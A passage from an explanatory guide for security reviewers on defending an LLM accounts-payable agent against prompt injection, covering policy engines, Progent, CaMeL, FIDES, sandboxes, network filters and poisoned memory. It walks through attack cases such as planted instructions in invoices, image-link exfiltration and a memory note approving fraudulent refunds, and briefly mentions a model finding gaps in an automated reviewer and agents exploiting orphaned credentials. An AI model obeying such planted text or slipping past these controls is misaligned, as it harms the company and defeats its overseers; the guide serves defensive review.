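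2. The software around the model holds the call and adds facts about the caller and the context, such as which clerk has signed in, which supplier the session concerns and how many emails the assistant has already sent.
3. The engine compares all this with its rules and returns a decision to allow the call, deny it or ask a person.
4. The software carries out the decision and records it.

The reviewer should check where the facts in step 2 come from. The model can't change the clerk's name if the sign-in system supplies it. But if the model fills in the name as an argument, a planted instruction can change it, and the engine will apply its rules correctly but to the wrong person.

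Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose guidance Help Net Security summarises, describe default-deny at the tool call as the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. Under default-deny, a policy engine refuses every tool call that no rule permits. This protects the company when developers add a tool and forget to write a rule for it, because the engine blocks the new tool. Rittenhouse and Johnson name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as engines that can apply such rules on a large scale.

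A default-deny rule for the assistant's email tool could look like this:

```
when the assistant proposes send_email:

    recipients = every address in "to", "cc" and "bcc"

    if the only recipient is the signed-in clerk
        ALLOW

    if there is exactly one recipient
       and it is on the approved contact list for this session's supplier
       and the message has no attachment
       and the assistant has sent fewer than 3 emails in this session
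        ASK the clerk

    in every other case
        DENY
```

The rule collects addresses from all three fields because a check on "to" alone would miss copies sent to other addresses. The assistant must not be able to change the session's supplier or the approved contact list, so the clerk has to choose the supplier in the interface, and finance staff have to maintain the list where the assistant can't edit it. If the rule took contact addresses from the current supplier database, the assistant could use the supplier update tool to add a stranger's address and then email it. The ASK branch depends on the clerk's attention, as does any approval by a person.

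The limit of three emails requires the software to remember earlier calls. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) argues that engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent can't enforce decisions that depend on history, because they judge each request alone. It proposes a protocol that adds signals such as past behaviour and cooling-off periods, and reports that each decision takes about 820 billionths of a second. The objection applies to many real deployments, but the surrounding software can pass a running count to an ordinary engine, as it does in the email rule. The reviewer should check the configuration for a count and for when it resets, because a limit of three emails per session achieves little if the assistant can start a hundred sessions.

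Rules also have to cover every path to the same result. Saltzer and Schroeder asked for a check on every access, a principle called complete mediation. The reviewer can compare the list of tools with the list of rules, then look for outcomes that more than one tool can produce. For example, if the supplier database emails a supplier whenever its record changes, the update tool can send email without triggering the email rule.

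### Letting a model write the rules: Progent

Writing rules by hand is practical for seven tools and a few kinds of request. For agents that accept any task, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. Ordinary software still checks each tool call against the rules.

In Progent's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list's task is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy model proposes letting the agent read email and post to Slack. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the agent's call to forward the inbox because no rule permits sending email, and returns an explanation.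 The agent then finishes the summary.

Revising the policy creates a risk because the policy model reads the same outside text as the agent. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that *P* permits, Progent applies the change automatically only when

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

so the new policy may permit fewer calls than the old one, or the same calls, but no others. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that the company chose beforehand. In the example, permission to post to Slack would need approval, while a later change that limits posts to the user's own Slack account would not.

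Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions.

| Setting | Success rate of attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy stays in force throughout | 2.5% |
| Progent accepts every expansion automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and each expansion | 0% |

The headline result of 1.0% comes from a setting that Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user who approves everything. The guarantee against unapproved expansion therefore had no effect in that test, and the rate stayed low because of the policy model's choice of tools for the task. On a second benchmark, ASB, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without Progent and 3.9% with it. Most of the attacks that succeeded against Progent used a tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a genuine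 one. Hand-written rules reduced the 3.9% rate to zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that an update may loosen the restrictions after the agent reads planted instructions. Comparing the old and new policies answers the second objection if whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person could realistically review them. The first objection still holds, because an attack can succeed without an expansion if the initial policy is too broad.

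Progent also assumes that the user's request is harmless. A clerk who pastes a supplier's email into the request breaks that assumption before the policy model writes any rules. In a control matrix, the reviewer should therefore list the check on each call as an enforced control and separately list the choice of rules as model-dependent, unless a person has reviewed them.

### The Agent Control Standard

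A policy engine can act only where the agent's software lets it intervene, and those places differ between products. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), which OWASP announced as a donation to its project in September 2026, is meant to make these places uniform. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines how agent platforms expose them and how a company can enforce policies through them.

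*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes the mechanism. Fogel wrote it for Pillar Security, a founding contributor that sells products in this field. Before an action runs, the agent's software calls a hook, a point where another program can step in. The hook passes the tool, its arguments, the identity involved and the earlier conversation to a separate "Guardian Agent". The guardian can permit, deny, modify or defer the action, or ask about it.

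Hooks run on tool calls, and also when the agent receives a message, reads or writes memory, retrieves documents or gives a response. They could help with parts of the worked example that a rule on tool calls would miss. For example, a hook on the assistant's response could remove images from the summary, which would close one route in S1.

A reviewer learns little from a claim that a product supports ACS, because a simple deployment can implement only a small mandatory core. Version 0.1.0 appeared on 27 May 2026. The roadmap in a copy of the project's repository, *Agent Control Standard*, describes version 0.1 as a public preview and lists extending the Model Context Protocol to support deny and modify operations as work for version 3. The reviewer should check which hooks are active and whether the product can stop an action after a refusal, because a control that can only report the action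 is detective.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has the same abbreviation. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a check around an email tool. The host (the software that runs the agent) submits the details before and after the call, receives a verdict and enforces it. In this example, the verdict can allow, transform or deny the call. Because the host enforces the verdict, an exported policy alone doesn't show that a denial has any effect.

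Either design can bring a model back into the decision. The term "Guardian Agent" could mean that either fixed rules or a model decides. Microsoft lists classifiers among the possible sources of facts for a policy decision. A rule that denies any email a classifier marks as suspicious runs in ordinary software, but it fails whenever the classifier does. Microsoft also provides for failures of the policy or its evidence. As with a classifier, the reviewer should check whether the settings let calls go ahead during an outage.

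### When the tool is permitted and the arguments are free

The email rule limits who can receive a message but not its content. If the clerk accepted the message, a planted instruction could still lead the assistant to send one supplier's bank details to another supplier's approved contact. The recipient may even be the attacker, because a dishonest supplier can be on the approved list.

The rule's ALLOW branch also has a gap. An email to the clerk's own address would satisfy the rule on both tool and recipient, but an outside image in the message could leak data, just as one in the summary could. Sending these messages as plain text would prevent that leak.

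The reviewer can look for such gaps by writing down which arguments each permitted tool leaves open:

| Tool | What stays free | Harm that remains | A tighter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | The body | Confidential details go to an approved contact | Software fills in a fixed template from this supplier's record |
| Web fetch, approved sites only | The rest of the address | Data leaves in a request to an approved site | The assistant chooses from a list of complete addresses |
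| Supplier lookup | The supplier's number | Other suppliers' details enter the context | Software permits only the session's supplier |
| Supplier update, postal address only | The new address | Letters go to the wrong place | The change waits until finance staff confirm it |

Tighter rules make the assistant somewhat less useful. With a fixed email template, it can tell a supplier that an invoice lacks an order number, but it can't answer an unusual question. If the company allows the assistant more freedom, the reviewer has to record which harm remains possible, but doesn't have to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

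Progent's example rule for Slack requires the recipient to be the user but allows any message. This prevents the agent from sending the summary to a stranger, but a planted instruction could still make the summary false. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text output from Progent's scope. They also exclude attacks that stay within the privileges the task requires, such as persuading an agent to favour one product among several valid choices. S3 is outside the scope for similar reasons, because the assistant makes no improper tool call when it reports that the false invoice matches the supplier's record.

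Separate limits on each tool can also fail in combination. OWASP describes an agent that retrieves sensitive data through one tool and includes it in a response, bypassing controls even though each tool enforces its own restrictions. Rules that track where a value came from can catch some of these cases.

### Sandboxes

Tool-call rules cover only actions that pass through a tool call. If an agent runs code, that code can reach whatever the machine it runs on can reach. The same is true of a file converter if it opens a malformed file that exploits a fault in it.

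A sandbox is a restricted environment that gives a program access only to selected files, accounts and connections. It may be a container, which separates programs that share one operating system, or a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for the stricter aim of letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing that data. A sandbox achieves confinement only if it also controls every route by which data could leave.

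Developers often run an agent on their own computer under their local user account, which gives it all the access they have. NIST suggests a sandbox, in the form of a tightly controlled container, as one way to let such an agent run code while limiting what it can interact with.

The accounts-payable assistant has no tool for running code, but suppose the company replaced the outside converter with one on its own servers. The converter would open files from anyone who can send email. The company could run each conversion in a fresh container that holds one document and has no network connection or database password. A faulty converter would then expose only that document. But the sandbox wouldn't make the converted text safe, because the text still goes back to the model and may contain a planted instruction.

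To assess a sandbox on paper, the reviewer reads the settings that connect it to its surroundings. The reviewer looks for shared folders, where a program may read or change files that other systems use, and for passwords and keys inside the sandbox that work on systems outside it. The reviewer also checks which account the program runs under and whether the sandbox keeps files between sessions.

### Outbound network limits

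An outbound network filter controls which machines a program can contact. It is useful against disclosure, but it would not prevent S2. Rittenhouse and Johnson list blocking outbound traffic as a step for containing an agent after something goes wrong.

The documents may show less isolation than a summary of them claims. Suppose the owner of the accounts-payable assistant provides this export, together with a note that its server "has no general internet access":

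| Rule | Destination | Purpose | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail server, supplier database, converter, model provider | The assistant's normal work | Allow |
| 2 | Internal name server | Finding network addresses | Allow |
| 3 | Web proxy | Web fetch | Allow |
| 4 | Package mirror | Software updates | Allow |
| 5 | Shared file store | Reports and backups | Allow |
| 6 | Everything else | None | Deny |

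Rule 6 is a sound default-deny rule. The filter controls only the first place data is sent, so the reviewer still has to find out where each permitted destination can send it next.

Rule 2 concerns name resolution, in which a computer turns a site's name into a numerical address. If the internal name server doesn't know a name, it usually queries other servers, and the query may reach one controlled by the name's owner. The query can therefore carry out a small amount of information even when the filter blocks every connection to that site. The reviewer should look for a setting that makes the name server resolve only approved names, and for a rule that prevents the assistant's server from using any other name server.

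Rule 3 sends web requests through a proxy, a server that can forward or refuse them. The reviewer needs the proxy's configuration, because the export shows only that the assistant can reach the proxy. An entry in that configuration that permits every site under a large hosting company's domain may include pages that anyone can rent, and an approved site may pass data on to others, as one did in EchoLeak. The proxy may also be unable to read the full address of an encrypted request, and then it can check the site but not the data the request carries.

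The package mirror in rule 4 is an internal copy of public software libraries. Some mirrors hold a fixed collection that staff have approved. Others download a missing package from the internet when a program requests it, which lets the program trigger outside requests and brings in code that nobody at the company has examined. The assistant doesn't install software during its work, so its server may not need this connection between updates.

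Rule 5 can let data leave the company, even though it looks internal, because a shared service connects every system that uses it. For example, if a reporting program reads the same file store and sends files to an outside accountant, data can travel from the assistant to the store and then to the accountant. Log collectors and message queues can create similar links. The reviewer should apply the path method again from each shared service, following the arrows until they end inside the company or leave it.

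Finally, the reviewer asks who can change these rules. If the assistant's service account can edit the allow-list, the assistant can remove its own limit. If any developer can add a site without a second person's approval, the exported rules may not be accurate after the day of the export. A list of accounts that can edit the filter and a history of recent changes would show how stable the rules are.

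### Where documents and systems differ

A control can be correctly configured and still miss part of the system. Progent, for instance, has a proxy mode that lets a company add it without changing the agent's code. In that mode, it can't check tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools don't pass through the proxy. A diagram that shows Progent between "agent" and "tools" might be accurate for most of the tools but wrong for the built-in ones. The reviewer can find this gap by asking which component receives each tool's calls first.

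Such gaps matter more with agents because a capable model may find them without an attacker's help, as GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally did in OpenAI's test of Auto-review. NIST also warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit vulnerabilities or use orphaned credentials (working passwords and keys that no longer have an owner).

The reviewer should therefore write down the assumptions behind every claim of isolation. "The assistant can't reach the internet" might become "The export of 3 June permits web requests only through the proxy. This assumes that the server has no second network connection, that the name server refuses unapproved names, and that no shared service forwards data outside." A network diagram and two more exports could support these assumptions, but confirming that the running system matches them would take a test by someone with permission to run one.

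## Keeping untrusted content away from decisions

Permissions and tool-call rules limit what an agent can reach, but a planted instruction can still determine which of the remaining actions the agent takes. Other controls are meant to stop outside text from determining any of the agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe, so it must not leak data through a link or steer a later step.

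### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply this principle, and each takes some freedom away from the agent.

The simplest design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the result. If a clerk asks for unpaid invoices from the supplier Harlow Paper, the model picks "list unpaid invoices" and ordinary software displays them.

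In plan-then-execute, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside content. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to tell Harlow Paper that an invoice lacks an order number. The model plans to read the invoice and send one email. Text in the invoice can change what the email contains but can't add a second email.

Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model, which returns a restricted answer such as yes or no, and a final step combines the answers. An agent that searches a set of files for invoices would use one model per file. A malicious file could cause its model to count it as an invoice, but it couldn't affect how any other file is treated.

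Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool by name, and the software inserts its contents only when the call runs.

Code-then-execute extends this approach by having the privileged model write a complete program, with conditions and loops, which software then runs on the untrusted data.

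Context minimisation removes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. It deals with instructions in the user's own request, such as those in a supplier's email that a clerk has pasted in. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the request before the model writes an answer from the results.

| Pattern | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What it costs |
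|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Any effect of outside data on the model | A pasted request may select the wrong action | The agent handles only requests the developers foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool calls outside the plan | The content of planned calls, and sometimes the recipient | The agent can't change course after reading a result |
| Map-reduce | One document's influence on the others | A false answer about the malicious document itself | The task has to split into separate documents with short answers |
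| Dual model | Outside text reaching the model that has the tools | False values in the variables | Extra model calls, and a planner that can't see what it handles |
| Code-then-execute | Steps outside the program | False values in permitted steps | The model has to foresee every case in advance |
| Context minimisation | The request's effect on later steps | Instructions that act before the deletion | The answer ignores details that only the request contained |

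A reviewer can check a claimed separation pattern by reading the code that assembles each model's context. The separation is incomplete if a converted invoice, an error message or a saved note can enter the context of the model that can call tools.

### A file assistant, from naive to hardened

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. One is an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer, for example by moving every tax-related PDF into one folder. They consider five designs for this assistant, assuming that an attacker controls the names or contents of some files.

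The naive design gives the model a command line. This lets the model do every task, but any file it reads could make it run arbitrary commands, and it might also delete files by mistake. The second design asks the user to confirm each command, but most users wouldn't understand the commands, and an attacker could make a harmful one look ordinary.

An action selector with a few fixed commands is immune to planted instructions because the model never reads a file. But this also removes most of its ability to judge what a file is about, which was the reason for using a model.

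Under plan-then-execute, the model commits in advance to the commands it needs, perhaps only "find" and "move". A planted instruction can't add a command, but it may still get the model to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The last design gives each file to an isolated model that can answer only yes, no or a category from a fixed list. A controller then moves the files without reading them. A malicious file can affect only its own treatment, though it may still end up in the wrong folder.

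The same design would suit part of the accounts-payable assistant. An isolated model could read each invoice and return only a date, an amount and an account number. But checking the format would not stop S2, because an attacker's account number is also valid. The software also has to track where the number came from.

### CaMeL: a record of where each value came from

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a system from Google DeepMind, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL combines the dual-model pattern with labels on data.

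The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program has to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model. The interpreter also labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are records about data, unlike the tickets Hardy proposed.

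Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to copy the bank account number from Harlow Paper's latest invoice into the supplier's record. The planning model might write this:

```
message = latest_email(supplier = "Harlow Paper")
text    = convert(message.attachment)
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", text)
update_supplier("Harlow Paper", bank_account = account)
```

The account number passes through the system as follows:

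1. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it. The source is an outside sender, and the readers are finance staff.
2. The converter returns the invoice as text. The interpreter keeps the outside sender among its sources and adds the converter.
3. The quarantined model returns an account number, which the interpreter stores in `account` with the labels of the text it came from. The planning model never sees the number.
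4. Before the update runs, the interpreter gives the policy the name of the tool, its arguments and their labels. The company's policy requires account numbers to come from finance staff. Because an outside sender is among the sources, the policy denies the call and gives the reason.

An instruction in the invoice to change other suppliers' records would have no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. An instruction to return a different account number could make the quarantined model do so, but the false number would carry the same labels as the true one. Separation alone would let the false number through, since the program contains a genuine update, but the policy in step 4 stops it.

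The policy also blocks a supplier's legitimate change of bank account. Someone in finance would have to confirm the new number and type it in, so that its source is an employee. Many companies would want this step for bank details anyway.

The readers label protects against disclosure. If a program put Harlow Paper's account number into an email to another supplier, the policy could compare the recipient with the permitted readers and block the email. This closes the email route in S1.

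### FIDES: a planner that may look, at a price

Microsoft's system, FIDES, uses similar labels but plans one step at a time. It can show the planner untrusted content and then restrict what the planner may do (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

Information-flow control is the general name for labelling data, carrying the labels over to whatever derives from it, and checking them before an action. In FIDES, one label records integrity, which is either trusted (**T**) or untrusted (**U**). Another records confidentiality as the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, it keeps the more restrictive result:

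**T** ⊔ **U** = **U**

{*A*, *B*, *C*} ⊔ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*B*, *C*}

The planner's context has labels too. If a tool returns data that would make these labels more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, have the quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy may then block later actions.

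FIDES can also force the quarantined model's answer into a fixed form, such as true or false, and record that form in the label. A policy can then accept the answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because a true-or-false answer cannot contain an instruction. This protects against hijacking but is less reassuring for fraud, since an attacker who controls the answer to "Does this invoice match our order?" may need nothing else. The reviewer therefore has to check what depends on the answer as well as how long it can be.

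Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first permits a consequential call only if it comes from a trusted context. The second permits data to go out only if every recipient may read it. With *R* as the set of recipients and *S* as the permitted readers, that means

*R* ⊆ *S*

The second policy applies even when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him sales figures, and Marco has asked about them but isn't cleared to see them yet. Once the agent has read both messages, only Alex may read what it writes, because he is the only person allowed to read both Priya's message ({Alex, Priya}) and Marco's ({Alex, Marco}). The agent therefore can't send its reply to Marco without permission.

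### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The table shows the number of successful attacks after they removed cases that were scored incorrectly in the benchmark. The other columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
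|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies contributed more than the variables to FIDES's result of zero successful attacks. Without the policies, FIDES did about as well as a much simpler defence in which the model discards unneeded tools at the start (20 successful attacks). The variables mainly help the agent keep working under the policies.

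The zero also depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no such list of future attacks, so the result shows that the policies hold when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right.

More capable models lose less task performance under FIDES. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Many of the banking tasks, which are the closest match to accounts payable, require the agent to read a file and do what it says. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES blocks most of these as intended. An ordinary agent does well on them because it follows instructions in documents, which also makes it vulnerable to malicious instructions.

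Published completion rates for CaMeL vary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites 67%. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 in banking.

In a newer benchmark, *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, succeeded between 0% and 6.4% of the time across several models. Some of these attacks adapted to the defence. These results are encouraging, but the adaptive attacks were not especially strong. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, they succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% for fixed attacks.

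AgentDojo's results can mislead. Costa and colleagues found that it counted some attacks as successful even though a policy had blocked the call. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some planted text overwrites information the task needs, such as the details of a bill to pay, so the agent fails the task whatever its defence.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it. A long program may therefore use several tools before a policy stops it at the last step. Its policies also apply to one call at a time, so they can't naturally express a rule such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, adds a check on the whole program before anything runs.

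The example program reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every move between points. The machine has five states: a start, one for each of the three calls, and an end. CaMeLoT marks the address as tainted because it came from the quarantined model, and carries the mark over to the message's recipient.

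A model checker, which is a program that examines all the reachable states, then tests a rule written in temporal logic:

**AG**(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

**AG** means "always, on every path". The rule fails at the third call, where the recipient is tainted. The model checker returns the path that leads there, and CaMeLoT has the planning model repair the program. It repeats the check until the program passes or reaches the repair limit.

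If a program has a loop, the map allows it to repeat or exit at every turn, so the check covers any number of repetitions. This may reject some safe programs. For the accounts-payable assistant, a useful rule would be

**AG**(call_update_bank_account ⇒ finance_confirmation_called)

which requires confirmation from finance at some point before every change to an account number.

CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL security policies that Nikolaou and colleagues tried to express. Most of the others depend on facts that exist only while the agent runs, such as who can open a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL's own checks are still needed. In a second test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans for handling a security alert, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote those plans to break rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT can express a wider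 range of rules but gives little evidence of how often such plans occur.

This kind of check suits a paper review because the program, the rules and the list of trusted sources are all documents, so a reviewer can test one against the others without running any tool or model. A failed check also gives the reviewer something close to a threat scenario, with a starting point, a sequence of steps and a forbidden result.

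The planning model writes a new program for each request, so a sample program in the file doesn't show what later programs will do. The reviewer can confirm from the configuration that the check happens before every program runs, then look for omissions in the rules. If the clerks need only a dozen kinds of job, the developers could write one fixed program for each, which would let the reviewer read every program the assistant will run.

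### Where the guarantees stop

All these systems can still let false content into a permitted action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. In accounts payable, a planted sentence could make the quarantined model misreport an amount. S3 also remains open.

The quarantined model can also leak whatever it receives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if it drafts a reply from sensitive data and an attacker's email, the draft may contain the data in hidden form. A policy that restricts who may read the data can catch this if the labels are correct. Giving the quarantined model one invoice at a time, without other suppliers' records, limits what it can leak.

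FIDES normally treats the agent's answer to its user as harmless and checks only tool calls, so an image in the assistant's summary could still carry data out, as in S1. Costa and colleagues say a company can apply policies to answers too, and Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. The reviewer needs to see that someone has set this up.

These defenses assume that some inputs can be trusted. Tallam and Miller, who write for a security company, object that CaMeL, like Progent, assumes the user's request is harmless. FIDES assumes honest tool descriptions, and later work on FIDES also assumes honest tools. S5, in which the converter changes after approval, breaks both assumptions about tools.

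Wrong labels are probably the most common danger in practice, and a reviewer can often find them in a configuration file. Microsoft's documentation for its version of FIDES lists these settings:

| Setting | Default | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| `enable_policy_enforcement` | On | If it is off, the system tracks labels and blocks nothing |
| `auto_hide_untrusted` | On | If it is off, the main model reads outside text directly |
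| `approval_on_violation` | Off | If it is on, a person can override a refusal |
| `allow_untrusted_tools` | None | Tools on this list run even in an untrusted context |
| `default_confidentiality` | Public | Unlabelled tool results count as public |

Microsoft calls its defaults secure because unlabelled results also count as untrusted. That is cautious about integrity, but the last default is permissive about confidentiality. If a developer forgot to label the supplier lookup, the confidentiality check would let bank details go to anyone, leaving only the integrity check.

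Content can also have the wrong label. Microsoft's work with GitHub, the code-hosting service, labels everything in a private code repository as trusted, but an employee may have copied a stranger's bug report into it. Similarly, the company's own supplier records contain words that suppliers chose.

Labels tend to spread until the system permits little. Microsoft acknowledges that once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the text. The AgentDojo table shows the effect on the ordinary agent, whose completion rate on the Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0% under labels and policies. Staff who face constant refusals may ask for exemptions, and each exemption granted reopens a route that the reviewer had counted as closed.

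Side channels remain open too. FIDES guarantees only that secret data doesn't flow directly to someone who may not read it. An observer may still be able to infer information from the agent's behaviour, such as the number of times a loop runs, the presence of an error or the time a task takes, which Tallam and Miller list as side channels. If the assistant fetched a supplier's web page once for every overdue invoice, the site's owner could count the visits to learn how many invoices were overdue. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee and rejected it, because it would in effect forbid any public action after the agent had read something secret.

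Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect a group of them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which every agent used CaMeL and a planted instruction still took effect. One agent put untrusted data into its request to another, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Their remedy preserves the labels by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On their own benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new channels.

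### Are these designs too restrictive to use?

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences keeping untrusted content away from decisions reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. It argues that the usual comparison is unfair because, in practice, agents without labels often ask a person to approve every consequential action, but benchmarks do not count those approvals against them.

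They propose counting approvals. If *v* is the number of calls in a task that break the policy and therefore need a person's consent, then

TCR@*k* = the share of tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*

Earlier studies compared protected agents with no human help (*k* = 0) against unprotected agents with unlimited help. On AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues found that basic labels could cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, takes the policies into account when planning. It cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. These counts assume that a person approves every request, and they come from tasks without attacks.

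PRUDENTIA avoids some approvals by asking the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. An email with ten tasks then needs one decision instead of ten. This is sensible for an email from a colleague, but it would be risky for an invoice from a stranger, because one click would make the whole document trusted input, including any instruction the user hadn't noticed.

The drop in completed tasks also seems to be shrinking. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the drop was generally smaller for stronger models and modest for the best. Some applications may have little to lose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that fixing the plan in advance would not harm most uses of an email assistant, since strangers' messages shouldn't determine its actions anyway.

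There is less evidence of adoption. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES had become part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft still describes the feature as experimental and offers it only for Python. GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results, and GitHub's command-line coding agent can enforce policies on them, but users have to switch on both features. The coding agent doesn't yet cover every tool, or any MCP server other than GitHub's. Companies can therefore obtain such a system today, but Microsoft gives no usage figures to show whether many have.

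If the outside converter in the worked example supplies no labels, the company can add them with Microsoft's open-source gateway, but for each tool it has to define the format of the results, write a function that assigns the labels, and choose or write a policy. The reviewer should ask for those three files when a design document says that the assistant uses information-flow control.

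## Memory, third-party tools and other agents

Most of the controls described so far act within one session of one agent. A threat can outlast that session if the agent saves a planted note, or if a supplier changes a tool after the company has approved it. It can also spread when one agent passes text or a request to another.

### Stored text that returns as trusted

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) illustrates the memory problem with an invented customer-support agent. A customer attaches a PDF receipt to a complaint about a late refund. Tiny text in the PDF instructs the agent to remember that this customer's refunds above $500 need no verification. The agent saves the instruction with its summary of the complaint and replies normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the note while handling a new request and approves a fraudulent $2,000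 refund. A reviewer who checked the logs of only one session would find nothing wrong.

Scenario S4, the planted note, works in the same way. The controls against it begin with a source record on every entry. For the accounts-payable assistant, an entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Harlow Paper |
| Type of fact | Invoice currency |
| Value | Euros |
| Original source | Email from an outside sender, 3 June |
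| Saved by | The assistant, in a named clerk's session |
| Expires | 3 September |

OWASP recommends recording the source of each memory and limiting how long an agent keeps it, but offers no evidence of how well these controls work. The software around the model has to record the source, because a planted instruction could make the model falsely enter "finance staff". If the assistant later condenses several notes into one, the new note has to list the sources of all the old ones so that a stranger's claim can still be traced to its origin.

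The type and value fields keep facts apart from instructions. If the store accepts only a few types of fact, such as currency and language, there is nowhere to save "this supplier's invoices no longer need checking". A free-text field with a filter for instructions would be much weaker. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports an experiment called Memmorph that disguised planted records as technical facts, incident reports or company policies. With three such records, attacks succeeded up to 85.9% of the time. Values in fixed fields can still be wrong, but a wrong currency does less damage than a false policy.

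An expiry date limits how long a bad entry can do harm. A 30-day limit would have removed the refund note before anyone used it. The reviewer should check that the limit runs from the date of the original source, because an assistant that rewrites its notes every week could otherwise renew a planted one indefinitely.

Rollback restores the store to an earlier snapshot, so the company loses every good note saved after it. Staff also have to know when the bad entry arrived to choose the right snapshot. If the store records where each entry came from, staff can instead delete everything that came from one email, including later notes that drew on it. Matsuoka points out that replacing the model doesn't remove a planted rule from memory, and recommends rebuilding the store from records of known origin. None of these methods recovers a payment the system has already made.

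Renewed authorisation means that a stored entry never counts as permission. If a note prompts the assistant to change a record, the software requests approval at that point, regardless of what anyone approved when the assistant saved the note. Software usually can't determine which text in the context prompted a call, so the practical rule is to require approval for any consequential call once the context contains notes from outside sources.

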